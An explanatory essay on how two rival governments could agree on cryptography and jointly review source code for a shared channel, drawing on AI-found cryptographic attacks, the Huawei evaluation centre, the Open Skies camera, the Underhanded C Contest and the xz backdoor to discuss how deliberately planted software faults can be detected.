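An algorithm can also fail when nobody has rigged it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature method that was a candidate for a NIST standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found it in about 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest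 version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as strong as their designers intended.

The same model made the best attacks on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. This doesn't threaten the full cipher. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green drew attention to this difference in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers a key, but a modest speed-up of an impractical attack needs expert scrutiny. Rival governments may well face this problem. If State A announces that it has broken State B's favourite cipher, State B can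 make up a test key and challenge State A to find it. But if State A says only that the cipher is weaker than people thought, State B may need months to find out whether this is true or a ploy to make it switch ciphers.

In November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The results include an attack that would need a large quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that against the actual standards the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also judged that the results don't break this type of cryptography. The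 cryptographers worry that someone may improve the attack. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

A few days later the older algorithms turned out to have problems too. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, another American AI company, announced that they had each independently discovered flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so better programming can't remove them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The companies didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

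The companies did tell the US government, however. If an American negotiator proposes an algorithm for a shared channel, a Chinese negotiator has to consider that Washington may know of a weakness that Beijing doesn't. The proposal may be honest, but Beijing would have no way to check. Chinese laboratories may also have found weaknesses that they haven't announced, so Washington has the same problem with Chinese proposals.

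The older algorithms have undisclosed weaknesses, and confidence in their main replacements has slipped a little. CIRG recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that a failed scheme is easy to replace. Using two schemes from the start gives the governments time to replace one that fails.

### Combining two algorithms

A combiner joins two algorithms so that the result is secure if at least one of them is. Suppose the states use two different methods to agree on secret keys, one that State A prefers and one that State B prefers. The first produces the key k_A and the second produces k_B. The program then calculates the key K that encrypts the messages:

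`K = F_A(k_A, t) ⊕ F_B(k_B, t)`

Here t is a record of everything the two devices sent while agreeing on the keys, and F_A and F_B are functions that scramble t under a secret key. State A might build its function from the American hash SHA-256 and State B from the Chinese hash SM3, both of which produce 256 bits. The symbol ⊕ combines the two results bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If an eavesdropper knows the whole first half but nothing about the second, every value of K remains equally likely. Because K depends on t, the two devices arrive at different keys and the connection fails if someone alters a message on the way.

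State A knows K in any case, because it has to decrypt State B's messages. The combiner protects both states against a third country that has broken one of the algorithms, and it lets them avoid arguing about whose algorithm is better.

The formula protects K if, in at least one half, both the method that produced the key and the function that scrambles with it are sound. If State B trusts its own key agreement and its own hash, it should therefore keep them in the same half. Otherwise, two weak algorithms from State A, one in each half, could spoil both. Many designs instead feed both keys into a single hash, which is simpler but makes the security of K depend on that hash.

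For signatures, the sender can sign each message with both methods, and the receiver accepts it only if both signatures are valid. A forger then has to break both methods. But two signatures that use random numbers have twice as much room for hidden bits, so the sender must take precautions against hidden channels in both. The second algorithm also adds code to audit, and a programming mistake in either one can give an intruder access to the whole computer.

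Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, a paper written with Daniil Zhukov, used a combiner to deal with the distrust between the United States and Russia. In their design, each country sends the other a commitment whenever it moves or services a warhead. The commitment hides the details, but the other country can later ask to see some of them and check that nobody has changed the record. The commitments depend on a hash, and neither country trusts the other's standard. The design therefore calculates both and writes one after the other:

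`H(x) = H_US(x) || H_RU(x)`

H_US is SHA-256 and H_RU is GOST R 34.11-94, an older Russian standard. To change a record without detection, a cheater would have to find a second record that matches the first under both hashes. This protection already has some value, because cryptographers found a theoretical weakness in the Russian hash in 2008. The protocol uses that hash because code for it was available, but a newer Russian standard could replace it.

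Perry presents the combined hash as safe unless both hashes fail. That is true for detecting changes to records, but not for keeping them secret. If someone in Moscow could recover the input from the Russian half, the American half would not protect it, because both halves contain information about the same record. The countries could fix this by encrypting the record with a combined key like K and committing to the encrypted version. An auditor should check which properties any combiner preserves, since one that prevents forgery may still leak information.

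### One-time pads and the Moscow hotline

When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, they avoided choosing an algorithm by using one-time pads, long lists of random numbers that both sides hold and use only once. Bellovin (2025), in *New White Paper*, explained that neither government would have wanted to show the other its secret ciphers or how it managed keys, whereas one-time pads were simple and had been publicly known for decades. The two governments could also exchange as much pad material as they wanted in calm periods.

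To encrypt the letter H, which computers store as 72, the sender adds the next number on the pad, say 200, and gets 272. The sender then divides by 256 and transmits the remainder, 16. The receiver subtracts 200 and, because the result is negative, adds 256 to recover 72. An eavesdropper who sees the 16 learns nothing about the letter, because each of the 256 possible pad numbers is equally likely and each would give a different character. A faster computer or a more capable AI model doesn't help, so the discoveries of 2026 don't affect one-time pads.

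The pad has to be as long as all the messages combined. For 10,000 messages of 2,000 bytes each, that is 20 MB in each direction. The original hotline's teleprinters, which ran at 66 words a minute according to Cryptolog, would have needed about 35 days to print that much text nonstop. Today the pad would take up a tiny part of a memory card. If every hourly test used a full-length message, the pad would last nearly 14 months.

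Each state can generate 20 MB of random numbers, and the two can add their lists together to make the pad. The pad is random if either list is, so neither government has to trust the other's generator. The encryption also can't carry hidden bits, because the text and the pad determine every byte sent.

A pad on its own doesn't protect a message from changes. An attacker who knows which encrypted byte stands for the digit 3 can add 5 to it, and the decrypted message will then report eight affected power stations instead of three. The program therefore needs to add an authentication tag. One kind of tag is as hard to defeat by calculation as the pad itself, and it uses another 32 bytes of pad per message, or 320,000 bytes for all 10,000 messages.

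Most failures of one-time pads have come from people handling them badly. During the Second World War, Soviet staff produced some pad pages twice, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic in a project called Venona. Bellovin lists it among several codebreaking successes that resulted from mistakes in producing or distributing keys. Both states would have to guard the pads, destroy each part after use and deliver new ones before the old ones run out. The program should erase every pad number immediately after use and refuse to send when none are left. The two states would want a second channel with an ordinary cipher in case the pad runs out, because in a long crisis they would use it up fastest and find it hardest to arrange a meeting.

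## Reviewing the source code together

Once the two governments have agreed on the specification and its algorithms, State B can start reviewing State A's 5,000 lines of source code. Its reviewers must check that the code does everything in the specification and nothing else. Treaty inspectors face the same task with measuring equipment. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Simmons's old laboratory, Sandia, proposes checking such equipment in stages. The states first agree on a complete list of what the equipment may do, and anything not on the list is forbidden. Inspectors then check the design against the list, the source code against the accepted design, and the compiled program against the accepted source code.

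Some of these comparisons are exact. Inspectors who have a trusted copy of a file can check that another file is identical to it, usually by comparing hashes, which leaves almost no doubt. Without a trusted copy, they need what Brotz calls a functional comparison, in which they work out what the new item does and compare that with the reference. Reading source code against a specification is a functional comparison, so some doubt remains even if the reviewers find nothing wrong. The two states should therefore review the source code once, as well as they can, and rely on exact comparisons afterwards.

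### Fixing the version and agreeing on the questions

State A first puts everything the reviewers need into one package: the source code, the specification, any libraries, the build instructions and the test messages. Both governments calculate the package's hash and write it at the top of every later document. State A then leaves the package unchanged until the review is over. If its programmers notice a mistake before then, they report it as a finding instead of quietly sending a new version.

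The US government's case against TikTok shows how hard it is to review source code when nobody can freeze a version. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had suggested that the American software company Oracle review the app's source code to address fears of Chinese interference. US officials explained their doubts to a court in July 2024. According to Complete Music Update (2024), ByteDance had put the code at 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows, and Oracle estimated that the review would take three years. Even that estimate assumed that the code would stay the same, but ByteDance updates it regularly.

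Oracle must have expected software to do most of the reviewing. If a careful reader manages 150 lines an hour, reading 2 billion lines in three years would take about 2,200 people working full time. At that rate, one person could read State A's program in 33 hours, or about a working week.

Oracle later took on a role in reviewing source code for TikTok's new American company. Senator Markey complained that Oracle had refused to give his staff more information about its work on the deal. Outsiders can't judge a review if they don't know what the reviewers looked at or what they were asked to find.

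For this reason the two governments should write down the questions before anyone starts reading. "Is the program secure?" is too vague, because no honest reviewer could ever answer yes. For State A's program, they might ask:

- Can any incoming message make the program write outside the memory set aside for it?
- Does anything except the key, the counter, the clock and the officer's text affect an outgoing message?
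- Can the screen show "delivered" when no valid receipt has arrived?
- Which requirement in the specification does each line of code serve?

Reviewers go through the program and write beside each line the number of the requirement it implements. This is tedious but useful. If they can't find a requirement for some lines, State A has to delete them or explain why the specification should include them.

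### Choosing reviewers, tools and a place

State B needs at least one reviewer who knows cryptography, one who programs in the language State A uses, and one who breaks into software professionally. It's better for them to send State A's programmers their questions in writing, because a programmer who explains the code in person can easily persuade a reviewer that it does what he intended, even when it doesn't.

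The reviewers will also want software that searches the code for common mistakes, traces where secret data can go, or sends the program large numbers of random messages. State B should bring its own tools, because State A could rig any it supplies. An AI model can also help, but it has to run on a computer approved to hold the code.

State B can measure how well its team and tools detect changes. Brotz suggested testing comparison methods on both deliberately altered and unaltered designs. State B's own programmers could make 20 changes to a private copy of the code and give it to the reviewers without telling them where the changes are. If the reviewers find 16, they catch about 80% of changes of that kind. Reviewing unaltered copies as well would show how often they raise false alarms. The test covers only the kinds of changes that the programmers think of, and a real adversary may think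 of something else.

State A can invite the reviewers to work in a closed room, give State B a copy of the code, or publish it.

| Setting | Who can see the code | What State A learns about the review | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed room run by State A | The few reviewers State A admits | Which files they study, for how long and with which tools | State B depends on State A's computers and timetable |
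| Exchange of copies | Anyone State B shows it to | Only what State B reports | State A can't tell who else has the code |
| Full publication | Everyone, including criminals and other governments | Only what State B reports | Attackers may study the code more closely than anyone who would report a flaw |

Companies prefer to have their source code reviewed in a closed room because the code is their product and a copy could end up with a competitor. Between two governments, a closed room causes more problems than it prevents, because State B's reviewers would read the code on a computer that State A had prepared, and that computer might not show them what is really in the package. Buying the computer in a shop doesn't help if State A then keeps it overnight. Brotz counts equipment as supplied by whichever side last had sole control of it.

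Exchanging copies suits a short message program better. The code contains no keys, and State A isn't trying to sell it. State B can read it at home, using methods it wants to keep secret, and calculate the hash on its own machine. Publishing the code would also let independent researchers from other countries review it. But it would expose the code to governments outside the channel that may want to disrupt it, so State A and State B should agree before either publishes it.

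### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain has tried a closed site on a large scale. In November 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's phone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre, with the head of the NCSC as chair and a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair.

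According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019. They needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, which typically took six months. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was influencing the centre. For 2019 the auditors found that Huawei had received three reports, all on minor issues, before British officials or phone companies did, and that it had delivered some of the hardware and software late. The oversight board was satisfied that the centre was independent.

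The staff examined 42 products in 2019, and four larger installations as the phone companies used them. The NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. They could cover that many only with tools that scanned all of the code. Huawei made the work harder by supplying different versions of the same product. Four phone companies were using five versions of one 5G base station, and the centre had to analyze each separately.

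In 2020 the centre finished 24 product evaluations, five larger ones and a report on software quality. Most of the work was too sensitive to do outside the secure building, where pandemic restrictions limited the number of people. American sanctions had also caused trouble in 2019 by delaying some of the centre's tools and equipment, because the centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American sanctions list. Huawei remained the company's indirect parent.

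### Nine years of matching binaries to source code

The centre's reviewers read source code, but the phone networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. To check that the binaries came from that source code, the centre had to build the code itself and account for any differences between the result and Huawei's binary. It first tried in 2011 and failed because the Huawei team responsible had been sending source code only for the features that British companies had bought, so the centre couldn't build the complete product.

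In December 2016 Huawei promised to hand over all the code and the build environment for every product. The complete code seems to have arrived from 2017 on, and the centre then matched it to one product. By the end of 2019 it could do this for eight builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board was pleased but not convinced that this would last, because Huawei treated the matching as a special project for Britain instead of making it part of its normal build process. In 2020 Huawei again met the requirement for eight builds, and promised to meet it for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

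For about its first seven years, the centre had no proof that the code it had read was the code in British networks. Its staff found hundreds of real flaws by reading the code, but they couldn't rule out extra code in the binary. State B should therefore make a successful build a condition of starting the review. If it can't turn State A's package into a working program in the first week, something is missing, and finding this out before anyone has read 5,000 lines saves a lot of work.

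### The "limited assurance" verdict

Because Huawei's workmanship was poor, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded in 2020 that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of the company's equipment. HCSEC found code that let outsiders overwrite memory, weak cryptography, default passwords, and many other basic flaws. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused any of them. It is hard to know how far to trust this judgement, since a competent saboteur would try to make a planted fault look like carelessness.

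The software engineer and privacy campaigner John Gilmore (2020) commented on the board's 2019 report in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*. He thought the centre had found "typical industry-wide security issues", and quoted the report's passage on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One version of Huawei's software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and more than 300 partial ones. A later version had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Gilmore also thought it unfair to blame Huawei alone for binaries that others couldn't reproduce, since hardly anyone in the industry had made a whole operating system reproducible.

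Gilmore is probably right that many manufacturers would have done badly under the same scrutiny, though only a similar review of Huawei's competitors could show how badly. That comparison matters more to a phone company choosing a supplier than to State B, which has to decide whether this program is safe. An intruder can use a common mistake as easily as a rare one, so a program can be better than average and still be unsafe.

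In 2020 Huawei dealt with all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported. Huawei and the phone companies also made good progress on replacing an operating system that had gone out of normal support, though at the start of 2021 they still had to deal with a quarter of the affected circuit boards. Even so, the HCSEC Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020. The centre kept finding new flaws of the same kinds, so fixing individual ones gave little confidence in the next product.

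In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions, the British government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. Because of the sanctions, Huawei was replacing American components with others. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some of the products, even though the centre's analysts were as good as before.

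### Reading the code and recording findings

State B's reviewers could start where the adversary's data enters the program. They would follow an incoming message through the code line by line, asking at each step what would happen if its contents were as harmful as possible. Then they would follow the secret key from when the program loads it until it erases it, noting every place it could leak. Finally, they would read the rest of the code, because State A could have hidden something in the part that looks least important.

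Reviewers can't rely on names or comments, so they have to look up what each function does in the program, even if its name is familiar. Huawei told its programmers not to use certain unsafe functions, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that some had redefined safe functions as unsafe ones. A line that appeared to call the safe function would then run the unsafe one. The NCSC suspected that some developers were trying to hide bad habits instead of fixing them.

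Two people should read each part of the code separately before discussing it, because if one mentions a suspicion early, the other will tend to look in the same place. For each finding, they record the file and line, the agreed question it relates to, what could go wrong, and, if possible, a message that triggers the failure.

State A should have its own team review the code at the same time. Before the two teams exchange their lists, each sends the other the hash of its list, so neither can add the other's findings and pretend to have found them. The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many mistakes both teams missed. Suppose State A's team finds 12 mistakes and State B's team finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. State B's team found 8 of the 12 mistakes that State A's team found, or two thirds. If its 10 findings are also two thirds of all the mistakes, there are 15 in total.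 The two teams together found 14, so about one is left.

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all mistakes are about equally easy to find. Neither is quite true. Mistakes that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other, so more probably remain than the estimate suggests. The estimate also doesn't count faults that someone designed to escape notice.

### Settling disputes and signing

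A test can settle some disputes. If State B believes a certain message will crash the program, both teams can send it and see whether it does. Other disputes are matters of judgement, such as when State B finds a passage suspiciously complicated and State A insists it is harmless. The two governments could agree in advance that State A will rewrite any passage State B can't follow. In a program this short, a rewrite takes a few days, whereas an argument about State A's motives could go on for months.

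Every correction needs its own review. In 2019 the Huawei centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment code that any customer could reach. The flaws were so serious that British companies had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired them on time, but its repair added a command that switched off other protections. If nobody had reviewed the repaired version, the companies would have installed a new weakness without knowing it.

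When the reviewers have no more findings to settle, State A puts the corrected code into a final package, and both sides calculate its new hash. They then sign a document to confirm that this exact package has passed the review. The document contains the hash, the agreed questions, the answers, and any remaining disagreements.

### The Open Skies camera

Reviewers can agree on all the technical questions and still not get a signature. This happened under the Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002 and allowed its members, eventually 34 of them, to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and take photographs. The photographs could show details as small as 30 centimetres, which was enough to recognize a tank but not the antenna on it.

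With a digital camera, the inspection had to cover software too. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, described how the members certified one. The country that owns the camera first makes test flights to find the height from which it shows detail as small as 30 centimetres, since flying lower would show finer detail. It gives the other members documents on the camera and its software, demonstrates the procedure and answers questions. Experts from the other states then come to check the results. On later flights, inspectors from the observed state sit in the aircraft and make sure the crew flies high enough. Afterwards both sides watch the software turn the raw data into pictures, copy them and erase the raw data, and they check the copies and the erasure.

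Russia was the first to present a digital camera. In September 2013, 58 representatives of 22 states took part in its certification, according to Interfax's *Russian Open Skies inspectors to test new optical-electronic system in Danish mission* (2013). The United States withheld its signature for eight months. Spitzer attributed the delay to American agencies that suspected the camera could gather more than it should. Others in the administration eventually persuaded them that 30-centimetre resolution means the same on a digital sensor as on film. TASS's *US certifies Russia’s new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* also reported heated debates in Washington and opposition from the Pentagon.

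Some American officers feared that Russia would manipulate the data after a flight. General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear forces, told Congress in 2016 that Russia could keep the raw data and later use software to bring out finer detail than the treaty allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty dealt with this by having the raw data erased in front of inspectors, but this works only if the equipment hasn't made a second copy, and hidden functions of that kind are the hardest to rule out. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the US Navy's nuclear missile programme, answered the same question as Rand but wasn't worried, because commercial satellites offered similar pictures.

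In September 2018 Russia presented a new aircraft, the Tu-214, with a type of camera that the members had approved in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) reported that 72 experts examined the aircraft at an air base near Moscow from 2 to 11 September. Of the 23 states that took part, 22 signed the result. The American delegation refused, and the Russian official in charge said that it gave no reason except "direct instructions from Washington".

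The treaty required every member's consent, so one refusal was enough to block the aircraft. A week later, a State Department official told the Senate that the United States had needed to consult more technical experts, but didn't explain what about. On 20 September, a State Department official said an extensive review had shown that the aircraft and its sensor met all the requirements. Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, reported that the United States signed on 24 September, 13 days after the others.

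The experts may really have needed those two weeks, but they had known the camera for years, and the refusal came when Congress was hostile to the treaty. In August, President Trump had signed a law that restricted money for certifying Russian equipment, partly because Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic Sea. The War Zone suspected that Congress wanted to make the treaty unworkable. Other quarrels had the same effect without involving any technical question, as when a dispute between Georgia and Russia stopped every member's flights in 2018.

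A signature on State A's program would also be a political act. State B's government might withhold it because of a trade dispute, even if its reviewers were satisfied. Leaders might also want to sign before the reviewers have finished, so that they can announce a working channel at a summit. The two governments could separate the technical judgment from the political one by having the reviewers sign the technical answers first, in their own document. Each government would then have a fixed time to accept the program or name the question it considers unanswered. This can't force anyone to sign, but it would show whether the objection was about the code.

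### Reviewers who keep flaws to themselves

The main objection to sharing source code is State A's original fear that State B's experts will find an unintentional flaw and keep it secret so they can exploit it.

American companies have faced this problem in Russia and China. A Chinese law that took effect in June 2017 requires foreign suppliers to submit to security inspections before customers in China can use their products. The same year, the press reported that a technology company had let a contractor for a Russian defence agency inspect security software that the Pentagon also used, because the company needed the inspection to get a certificate for the Russian market. An opinion column in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, argued that such inspections let governments steal a company's ideas and look for flaws to use against its other customers. The column gave no example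 of an attack that began with an inspection, though victims could seldom tell if one had.

Western governments attract the same suspicion. Gilmore assumed that Britain's spies and their American friends were keeping the Huawei flaws to exploit them, and wondered whether Huawei had even been told. The HCSEC Oversight Board, however, reported that since 2012 the centre had sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, with one exception. If a flaw could threaten the whole country, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while Britain protected itself, and it did so in 2019. That precaution is reasonable, but it meant that for a while British officials knew about a serious flaw that Huawei couldn't repair.

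The Cipher Brief listed several ways to reduce the danger, not all of which suit a shared channel. Customers can install updates quickly and separate their networks so that one break-in doesn't open everything. Separation helps even against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, which updates can't fix. Companies can also add protections to the version they sell in a particular country. State A can't do this, because the review is useful only if both states run the package that the reviewers read. Independent laboratories could test the program under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluations, but the two states would first have to find a laboratory they both trust.

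The column's long-term suggestion was to build more products on open source code, which anyone can read. An inspector then sees nothing that other experts can't see, and someone else may report a flaw that the inspector keeps quiet about. CATALINK's code is published for the same reason. This approach works only if capable people read the code, and a messaging program used by two governments may not attract many of them.

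State A has some protection that a software company lacks. A Russian inspector can study an American product without relying on it, but State B would run State A's program. If State B finds a flaw and keeps it secret, its own copy remains vulnerable to attack by State A and by any third country that finds the same flaw. State B can't secretly fix its copy, because the hash would change. It could still put a filter in front of its computer to block messages that exploit the flaw, which weakens its incentive to report it.

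State A can do more by making a hidden flaw less useful, for example by putting its receiving computer behind the one-way link described earlier. It should also search its own code as hard as it expects State B to before handing it over. State B may still find a flaw that State A's experts missed, but the code is only 5,000 lines long, so those experts have a fair chance of finding any flaw first.

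## Finding faults planted to look like mistakes

If State B's reviewers find a secret password in State A's program, they have caught State A cheating. A competent saboteur would instead leave out a security check, as honest programmers often do by mistake. If reviewers found the omission, State A could apologize, fix it and deny that it was deliberate.

Such a fault is also harder to find than an honest mistake. Honest mistakes can occur anywhere, including where ordinary testing exposes them. A saboteur can run the same tests in advance, choose a fault they don't detect, and put it where reviewers pay least attention.

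### Why the code can't prove intent

*Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) lists the properties that make a weakness useful to a saboteur. One is plausible deniability, or how easily the weakness would pass for an accident. Its example is a flaw in Debian, a free operating system. In 2006 a Debian programmer deleted some lines from Debian's copy of OpenSSL because his debugging tools had flagged them as probable bugs. Without those lines, the random number generator had only 15 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker had to try at most 2^15 = 32,768 possibilities. The flaw lasted until May 2008. It was apparently an accident, but the code would have looked the same if he had weakened it deliberately.

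A saboteur also wants to stop others from using the weakness, which Schneier and colleagues call control. The Debian flaw gave its creator no control, since anyone who discovered it could exploit it. Dual_EC_DRBG gave a great deal, because an attacker needed the secret number behind its constants, but those unexplained constants also attracted suspicion. On the open internet, a saboteur may have to give up some deniability to gain control.

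On a private channel, only someone with the key can reach the code behind the authentication check. If State A left out a simple check in that code, the fault would look like carelessness, but almost nobody except State A could exploit it. State B should therefore judge each fault by what it lets an attacker do, not by the apparent motive.

### The 2015 Underhanded C Contest

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write readable C code that secretly does harm. In 2015 the organizers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and based the task on treaty inspection, as Craver explained in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (2016). In the task, two imaginary countries have agreed to dismantle warheads. Their detector compares an object's radiation spectrum with a reference and outputs only "yes" or "no". Contestants wrote the comparison function,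 which had to work correctly in general but answer "yes" to a fake under special conditions that the host country could arrange.

The contest drew more than 40 entries. Contestants explained their tricks in a separate file so that the judges could read the code without knowing what was wrong with it. Short, readable programs scored higher, as did faults that the host could trigger easily but that rarely occurred by accident. Contestants also earned points if a fault could still pass for an innocent error after it was discovered. Before the results were announced, NTI reviewed them from the point of view of real inspectors.

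In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) invited readers to find the flaw in his 66-line winning program. Two of its files use different definitions of `float_t`, the number type that stores the measurements. One file defines it as 8 bytes long, but the file that compares the spectra uses the definition in C's standard mathematics library, which is 4 bytes long by default. The comparison function therefore reads each measurement as two shorter numbers. It covers only half of the spectrum and hardly distinguishes strong signals from weak ones, so a fake containing a little nuclear material could pass. Craver found nothing suspicious in the rest of the code.

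A C compiler translates each file separately, so it never processed the two definitions of `float_t` together. The conflict would have surfaced under a coding rule that requires every file to include the header (a list of shared definitions) that declares its own functions. The comparison file would then have contained both definitions, and the compiler would have stopped with an error. MISRA C, a set of coding rules that the car industry developed for safety-critical software, has a rule to this effect. The widely used compiler GCC can flag most violations if the programmer turns on its `-Wmissing-prototypes` warning.

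About a third of the entries relied on a special value called NaN, "not a number", which results from calculations such as 0/0. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something comes out false. If a program rejects an object when its score is below the threshold, it will accept an object whose score is NaN. Simple rules would have caught this and several other tricks:

| What the contestant did | Rule or check that exposes it |
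| --- | --- |
| Gave one type name two meanings in different files | Every file includes the header that declares its functions |
| Let an invalid number reach the final comparison | The program accepts only if a comparison is true |
| Recorded errors in a copy of a variable that nothing reads | A compiler warning for values that are set but never used |
| Typed `sinf`, a sine, for `isinf`, a test for infinity | At least one test for every branch of the program |
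| Divided by a time that is negative if someone sets the clock back | A range check on every value from outside |

NTI's announcement of the winner, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, noted that there were no standards for writing and reviewing arms control code. The two governments would have to agree on their own rules, preferably before State A starts programming, and then run the automatic checks on every version.

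A rule stops only the trick it describes, and an intelligence service would probably think of more tricks than the contestants who all chose NaN. The contest also didn't measure how often an auditor would miss such code, because the judges knew every program was rigged.

### The xz backdoor and the files people install

Careful reviewers can also miss a planted fault because they read the wrong files. In 2024 investigators found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the attacker hid malicious code in test files and changed the build scripts to extract it and link it into the software. The code targeted sshd, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The altered script that started the extraction was only in the release archives, so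 developers who read the public repository couldn't see it. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, noted that odd performance gave the attack away.

Attackers had used a cruder version of this method in 2010 and 2011, when they replaced the release packages of two file transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. Entering ":)" as the user name in the altered vsFTPd gave full access to the server.

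State B's reviewers therefore have to read everything in the exact package whose hash both states recorded, including build scripts and test messages. Test files are a good place to hide code because people expect them to contain meaningless data. State B can delete them, rebuild the program and compare the result with the normal build. If the build fails or the binary changes, something in the test files is part of the program. State A could also replace each test file with a few readable lines of code that generate it.

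### What a second review adds

Suppose State A has planted one fault, and a careful pass by State B's reviewers has a 0.6 probability of finding it and a 0.4 probability of missing it. Two independent passes both miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it with probability 0.84. A third independent pass would raise that probability to about 0.94.

State A's own review, however thorough, adds nothing here, because its reviewers either know about the fault or report to someone who does. Comparing the two teams' lists therefore helps only with honest mistakes. A third country's reviewers would help, provided State A had no influence over them. If State B proposes a correction to the code, it could plant a fault of its own there, so only State A's reviewers count for that change.

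The figure of 0.84 also depends on the two passes being independent. Reviewers who trained at the same agency and run the same tools tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that nobody on State B's team would recognize a quarter of the faults State A might plant, and that each pass finds 80% of the others. One pass still finds a fault with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. But two passes find it with probability 0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.72, and more passes can't raise this above 0.75. If the first pass misses the fault, the second has a 30% chance of finding it, compared with 60% if the passes were independent.

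Students in a graduate security course hid faults in a 2,000-line voting program, and two teams then audited each altered version. Both teams found about two faults in three, and one fault escaped both, although the students knew the original program.

State B can use these figures to decide how much a clean review should reassure it. If it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that State A planted a fault, two independent passes that find nothing reduce this to about 14%. With the shared blind spot, it falls only to about 22%. The 50% is a guess, but the comparison shows what State B can gain by making the second pass different from the first. One reviewer could follow incoming messages forward through the code, while another works backwards from each point where data leaves the program. A third could write their own version of a function from the specification and compare it with the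 original.

State A might plant several faults in the hope that one goes undetected. If State B had an independent 0.84 chance of finding each of three faults, it would find all three only 59% of the time, but it would find at least one over 99% of the time. Three exploitable faults in 5,000 lines would also be harder to pass off as accidents than one.

### Measuring a team with seeded faults

State B can base a figure such as 0.6 on seeding, the test described earlier in which its programmers hide known faults in a private copy. But if the reviewers find 16 out of 20 faults, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, because the sample is small. Even a team that finds all 20 might be missing one fault in seven. State B could narrow the range by seeding more faults across several programs of the same type, since a hundred in one short program would make it too faulty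 to review sensibly.

The result of a review also depends on what the reviewers know. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces a puzzle that the computer scientist David Wagner posted after a study with Ka-Ping Yee. Wagner and Yee had put a bug into Pvote, a voting program, and told reviewers that a particular 100-line region contained at least one. They also warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie, except when answering factual questions that the reviewers could check. These arrangements save time, but a team that knows where to look will do better than one searching 5,000 lines that may contain no bugs.

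Wagner and Yee chose a bug that would survive the usual pre-election tests, as a saboteur would. But they added it to Pvote's existing code, which was written to be secure. State A could instead design its whole program around a fault, so that the surrounding code makes the fault look natural.

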